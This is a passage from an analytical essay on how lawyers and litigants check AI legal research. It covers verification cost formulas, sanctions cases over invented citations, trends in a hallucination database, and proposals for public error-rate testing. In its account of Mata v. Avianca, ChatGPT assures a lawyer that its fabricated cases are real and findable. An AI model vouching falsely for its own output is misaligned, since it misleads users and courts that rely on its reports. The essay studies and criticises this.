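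A simple calculation shows how expertise and the AI's accuracy pull in opposite directions. If an AI answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and a check takes *t* minutes and catches a share *c* of its errors, a person who checks every answer spends on average

*t* / [(1 − *a*) × *c*]

minutes for each error she catches. The times and detection rates in this table are invented for illustration.

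| Time spent per error caught | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant (20 minutes per check, catches 20%) | 6.7 hours | 33 hours | 167 hours |
| Lawyer outside her field (15 minutes, catches 50%) | 2 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| Evidence lawyer (3 minutes, catches 80%) | 15 minutes | 75 minutes | 6.25 hours |

On these figures, the evidence lawyer finds an error in about 1/27 of the time the tenant needs. But when the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 99%, each error takes 25 times as long to find, which nearly cancels her advantage. Spending six hours to find an error is still worthwhile if it would lose a client's case, but not if it's in a routine email, and a lawyer with an afternoon deadline may not have six hours.

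Experts, too, can reduce accuracy by overruling the AI. If the evidence lawyer catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects only 2% of right ones, she is 40 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, a far higher ratio than participants achieved in any of the experiments with laypeople. By the override condition, she would improve on an AI that is right less than about 97.6% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she would do better to check the rule book when she doubts an answer than to substitute her own straight away.

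A lawyer cannot easily find out which column of the table applies to her. Williams observes that professional rules call for practitioners to test their AI tools or delegate the testing to experts, although neither the methods nor the experts exist yet. Without them, she is likely to rely on her own experience with the tool. Swoopes and colleagues cite research in which people made repeated legal decisions with AI advice, and the accuracy of the advice strongly shaped how their trust developed. Learning from experience is reasonable but slow. After 50 right answers in a row, an AI could still have an error rate of nearly 6%. She also has to check each answer to know it was right, and the checking becomes harder to justify to a client paying by the hour as the run of right answers gets longer.

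## Invented citations in court and the duty to verify

Researchers have no reliable estimate of how often practising lawyers catch an AI's errors, but judges have described many that lawyers missed. A judge who finds an invented case in a filing often orders whoever signed the filing to explain how the case got there. These explanations, some of them sworn, show how people check an AI's legal research when a real case depends on it.

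### Four checks that failed

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart, and the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. The passenger's lawyers replied with a brief that cited at least six decisions that do not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings on AI-invented material, they had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases.

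The lawyer who did the research later told the court that he had searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He said he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. He had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that they were all real and that he could find them in standard legal databases.

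The search was a good check and gave the right result, but he explained that result away, which is a clear case of automation bias. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases either, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered copies, and the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also generated. Castel called the legal analysis in the fake *Varghese* opinion gibberish, so reading it carefully could have exposed it. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

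In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer told the California Court of Appeal that he had written his drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the prose, and run the result through other AI platforms to look for errors. The court fined him $10,000, and the fine did not depend on whether this account was true. He had not read the final text before filing it, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. If he did use the other platforms, they did not prevent this. A program that looks for errors in a brief without opening the cited cases can test only whether a quotation sounds plausible, and invented quotations usually do.

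The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with Claude. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and, despite this warning, filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

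Large firms make the same mistakes, though fewer of the recorded cases involve them. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, found that about 90% of the firms in 114 American lawyer cases up to October 2025 were small or consisted of one lawyer. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in New York for about three dozen errors. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that some of these were fake passages attributed to real cases, and that the firm described some of the errors as clerical. Someone checking those citations might have stopped after finding that the cases existed, and so missed the fake passages.

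An AI policy does not ensure that anyone follows it. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents with hallucinations even though the firm's written rules required lawyers to verify an AI tool's output independently.

### Asking an AI and opening the source

A lawyer learns something from a check only if its result depends on whether the citation is real. Suppose a chatbot without access to a legal database confirms 98% of real cases when asked, but also 90% of the cases it has invented. Its "yes" multiplies the odds that a case is real by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Suppose instead that the lawyer searches a legal database that contains 99% of real cases, and that a search for an invented case returns a match once in a thousand tries. Finding the case multiplies the odds that it is real by 990, and not finding it divides them by about 100.

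The numbers are made up, but there is good reason to expect a large difference, because the chatbot produces its assurance much as it produced the citation, while the database holds the text the court issued. A chatbot that confirms whatever a lawyer shows it is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, so asking it again adds no evidence. A second chatbot helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Opening the source also lets the lawyer see whether the quotation is there and what the court decided.

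An AI that can search for the cited cases is more useful than one that merely vouches for them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and tested how well five models could detect them. GPT-5, working through each excerpt in several steps, achieved a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it found that share of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*, the share of its alarms that were justified), was 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of judgments, the precision follows from them:

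*P* = (F1 × *R*) / (2*R* − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) = 41%.

About three in five of its alarms would then be false, and it missed nearly one error in six. A lawyer can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes by opening the case, but a missed error may go into the filing if she assumes that unflagged text is correct. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and all five models did poorly on subtle errors. Liu and colleagues found that restricted access to legal information limited even the best systems. People who cannot afford a commercial database face the same obstacle, as did the lawyers in *Mata*.

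### Whether the number of cases is still rising

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material. He also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them American. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American entries (59%), and lawyers were involved in 587 (39%). Many entries record only a warning.

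The share of cases involving self-represented litigants has barely changed. It was 308 of 524 American cases (59%) in 2025 and 405 of 668 (61%) in 2026 up to 27 July, according to *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026). By Cohen-Sasson's figures, people without a lawyer bring about 17% of federal civil cases. That figure is not directly comparable, because the database also covers state courts, where more people represent themselves, but the gap is wide.

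Reports disagree about whether cases are still increasing. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the problem as accelerating, because the 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 already exceeded the 526 in all of 2025. In early April, Charlotin said the rate was still increasing, in an NPR report reposted in Currier's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Within weeks, he told Scientific American that the number had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. In October, Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reported new research in which cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

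The database's running total helps settle this. The first figure in the table comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the second from Charlotin's own page, and the third from Vaquill.

| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
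| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

About 90% of the 712 decisions dated from 2025, or fewer than two a day. Additions then ran at about five a day and showed no sign of speeding up. Some were older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the decision dates are a better guide to the pace. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), published in October, counts 2,203 decisions, 1,264 of them from 2026. That is about 400 a quarter over a little more than nine months, close to the plateau Charlotin described.

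The number of cases therefore rose steeply during 2025 and levelled off in early 2026. Legal Reader's figures are consistent with this, because half a year at the new level easily exceeds a whole year that began with very few cases. A separate count of federal cases in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) also fits a steep rise before the plateau, with 367 cases in all of 2025 and more than 225 in the first quarter of 2026.

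The decline that Keckley reports is plausible but harder to confirm. By October the database held 939 decisions from before 2026, at least 227 more than in late December, so about a quarter of them were added late. Late additions on that scale could erase a modest decline in the most recent quarters.

The number of errors could change even if the number of decisions holds steady. Judges may write about only some of the invented citations they find, and the database relies partly on people sending in cases. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) cautions that Charlotin does not openly document how he collects the data. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. If that number is growing, the error rate per filing may be falling.

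Better models do not obviously explain the plateau. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than early versions of GPT-4o. If each citation carried that risk independently, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one invented citation (1 − 0.9343²⁰). The real chance is probably lower, because invented citations are likely to cluster in difficult briefs.

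### The errors that courts notice

Legal Reader also reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal forms, analyzed 3,609 errors in these cases. Invented citations made up 53% of the errors, misrepresented cases 26% and false quotations 20%. These percentages cover only the errors that courts noticed, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others. A clerk who searches for an invented case by name finds nothing, but to discover that a real case does not support an argument, she has to read the case and understand the argument.

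If courts detected 90% of invented citations but only 10% of misrepresented cases, then for every 100 errors in the analysis, filings would contain about 59 invented citations (53/0.9) and 260 misrepresented cases (26/0.1). Misrepresented cases would be more than four times as common as invented citations in filings, even though the database records about twice as many invented citations. Nobody has measured the detection rates, so the database can't show which error is more common.

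Opposing lawyers can miss even crude fabrications. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers did not tell the court about the false quotations and seem to have learned of them from the court's own order. The judges therefore declined to award them legal fees as part of the sanction.

The database does include some subtler errors. The sample Charlotin published in spring 2026 includes an Alabama case in which a lawyer using Westlaw's CoCounsel cited a decision that a later court had overturned. But the same filing also contained an invented case, which may have prompted someone to look more closely.

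The faulty hearsay answer would never appear in the database, because the tenant would leave the neighbour's remark out of her evidence and her filing would contain no error for a judge to find. The landlord's lawyer might realise she could have used the remark, but he would have no reason to mention it, because her mistake would help his client.

### What lawyers, litigants and judges must do

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is the main national guidance for American lawyers on using AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should reasonably understand what an AI tool can and cannot do, and how much they check should depend on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results" (quoted in Williams). For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts may not need to review every summary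 when using it on a larger set.

This professional rule rests on the argument that a tool's track record can justify deferring to it. That is sensible if the test was large enough and resembled the real task. Williams adds that a tool's performance can change even within a named version, and that a record on short documents may not carry over to long ones.

English judges took a stricter approach in *Ayinde* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one of them, a solicitor filed papers in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. His client, a layperson, had done the research with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments, before using it professionally, whether they did it themselves or relied on someone else's.

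In 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations in a dispute over a fireworks show, as Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports. Quoting *Noland*, the judges wrote that no court paper should contain a citation, whatever its source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". Courts also do not accept a high share of accurate citations as an excuse. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer with 23 fake citations argued that 90% of his citations were accurate, and the court rejected the argument.

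Requiring lawyers to read the authorities they cite would have prevented all four failures described above. Lawyers would have to check whether each citation is real instead of relying on an AI's assurance. Reading the authorities also catches false quotations and many misstated rules, which a search for the case name does not.

The duty to verify offers less protection when the AI misapplies a rule. If the tenant represents herself, she can read Rule 801(c), verify that the AI quoted it accurately, and still leave out the neighbour's remark, because she lacks an evidence lawyer's knowledge of hearsay. A lawyer who reads a decision before the AI's account of it could avoid the misplaced confidence that Recchia and colleagues found in people who saw the AI's answer first.

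Newer rules concentrate on invented material. New York's court system has adopted a model rule that individual judges may apply from June 2026. It requires anyone who uses AI, including people without a lawyer, to review a filing carefully and ensure that it contains no fictitious cases or statutes. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a Texas proposal under which everyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A litigant without a law degree can meet much of this duty with a free case database. Williams found no research on whether such litigants can judge the quality of legal writing by AI, which careful review requires.

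Penalties give lawyers a reason to comply, but not a very strong one. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026) presents Adam Feldman's analysis of 100 recent cases, in which serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the problem. Lawyers who shifted blame or gave misleading explanations fared worse. Honest explanations deserve credit, but leniency after discovery does little to encourage checking beforehand. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, even immediate feedback and a reward for each right answer did not stop people from following a faulty chatbot.

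Judges also rely on AI drafts without checking them. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, describes a federal judge in Mississippi who issued an order that a clerk had drafted with AI. The order cited a nonexistent decision, invented passages of legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above him, vacated a later order in the case and sent the case to another judge.

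The European Union's AI Act addresses this risk, which it calls automation bias. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. High-risk systems include AI intended to help courts research facts and law or apply the law to facts. This category does not cover a lawyer's research tool or a tenant's chatbot. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for AI used by courts to 2 December 2027.

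In the experiments, people who knew that the AI made mistakes still accepted many of its wrong answers, so the results give little support for relying on awareness alone. Letting judges override an AI helps only if they can tell when to do it. Developers could help judges more by showing the relevant passages before a draft conclusion, since people in the Google DeepMind experiment judged factual claims better when they saw evidence without a verdict.

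### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that generative AI will often have negligible net value for lawyers, because they may lose the time it saves by checking everything it produces. He argues that AI has no reliable connection to reality and that users cannot see how it reaches its output. Lawyers have overriding duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, so the more work they hand to AI, the more they have to verify by hand.

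The argument comes down to a comparison of times. Let *H* be the time a task takes by hand, *D* the time it takes to get a draft from the AI, and *V* the time needed to check that draft. The AI saves time only if

*V* < *H* − *D*.

A lawyer might need five hours to research and write a memo without AI, or one hour to get an AI draft that cites 20 decisions. Reading those decisions at 12 minutes each would take another four hours, so she saves time only if she skips some of the reading. She then risks citing invented decisions, as the lawyers in *Mata* did.

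Lawyers always had to read the authorities they cited, so the duty to verify is fair and AI did not create that work. The paradox remains, though, because AI changes when the reading happens. A lawyer who researches by hand reads decisions in order to find and choose them, so she has done much of the verification before she starts to write. With AI, she receives the citations first and has to read the decisions afterwards. AI saves her the time of searching and writing, which may be a small part of the job.

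A better reply is that checking is sometimes much quicker than doing the work. Reviewers in the default-judgment trial could compare the AI's claims with the file. Both they and the law students who used Vincent AI in another trial saved time without a measured loss of accuracy. So the net value is not always negligible, though neither trial shows that any remains after full verification.

Software can also reduce *V* considerably by checking whether a case exists and contains a quotation. But GPT-5 missed nearly one in six errors in tests by Liu and colleagues, so a lawyer bound by the Sixth Circuit's standard would still have to read every case. Princeton CITP points out that newer models may increase the work because they cite more cases per document, including less familiar ones.

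Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for errors of omission, because finding them means repeating the research, which makes *V* roughly equal to *H*. It is weaker for work a lawyer can check at a glance, such as a shortened version of her own letter. The argument is also about lawyers, who could do the task without AI. Because the tenant could not, the AI's value to her includes any help she would otherwise have gone without.

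### Evidence about the tools

Williams, who works for New York's appellate courts, cites the paradox in his proposal to ground reliance on legal AI in evidence. He argues that lawyers must either check everything or take an unknown risk, because they have no data on where a tool tends to fail. Risk analysts measure how often a failure occurs, how serious it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Studies of legal AI have measured only frequency, and only for particular tools at particular times.

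A simple calculation shows what such data would be good for. A check is worth making if its cost is less than

*p* × *c* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the item is wrong, *c* the chance that the check reveals the error, and *L* the loss if the error gets through. A lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour spends $25 on a five-minute search for a cited case. With GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, a search that almost always exposes an invention, and a loss of $3,000 (the median penalty), the check is worth about $197. It would still pay if courts penalised only one invention in seven, even ignoring the harm to the client. For a misapplied rule, she can't do the calculation, because nobody has measured *p* or *c*.

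Williams examined the rules, policies and training materials that govern AI in New York's courts, and found that they repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist. They prescribe procedures instead, such as training, written policies and human review. One advisory document directs legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates, although they have little money or expertise to do so. Lawyers may run private trials on a few documents, but they don't usually publish the results, so other firms have to repeat the work.

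He proposes that computer scientists and lawyers build a shared system to replace this improvisation. It would include public test questions with reference answers, updated as the tools and the law change. The results would give separate error rates for each task and kind of error, along with the tool's version and the jurisdiction. Software would let a law firm or legal aid office run the same tests on its own confidential documents. Users could then set standards for each kind of work, accepting more errors in an exploratory memo than in a court brief.

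Keeping such a system current would be difficult. Lawyers and researchers still cite the Stanford-led 2024 tests of legal research products. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin calls the study outdated and criticises people who use it against today's products. He developed an automated citation checker, so he has a stake in the subject, but he is right that the figures describe old versions. Experts would also have to agree on the correct answers, and in law they often disagree. Williams allows for this by letting different groups of lawyers maintain their own reference answers, though he leaves open who would resolve conflicts between them.

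Published error rates could also lead people to defer to the tools that score best. The measurements would therefore have to cover people too, including how often lawyers and laypeople each catch a misapplied rule. A legal aid office could then decide which questions its clients can safely check themselves and which need a lawyer.
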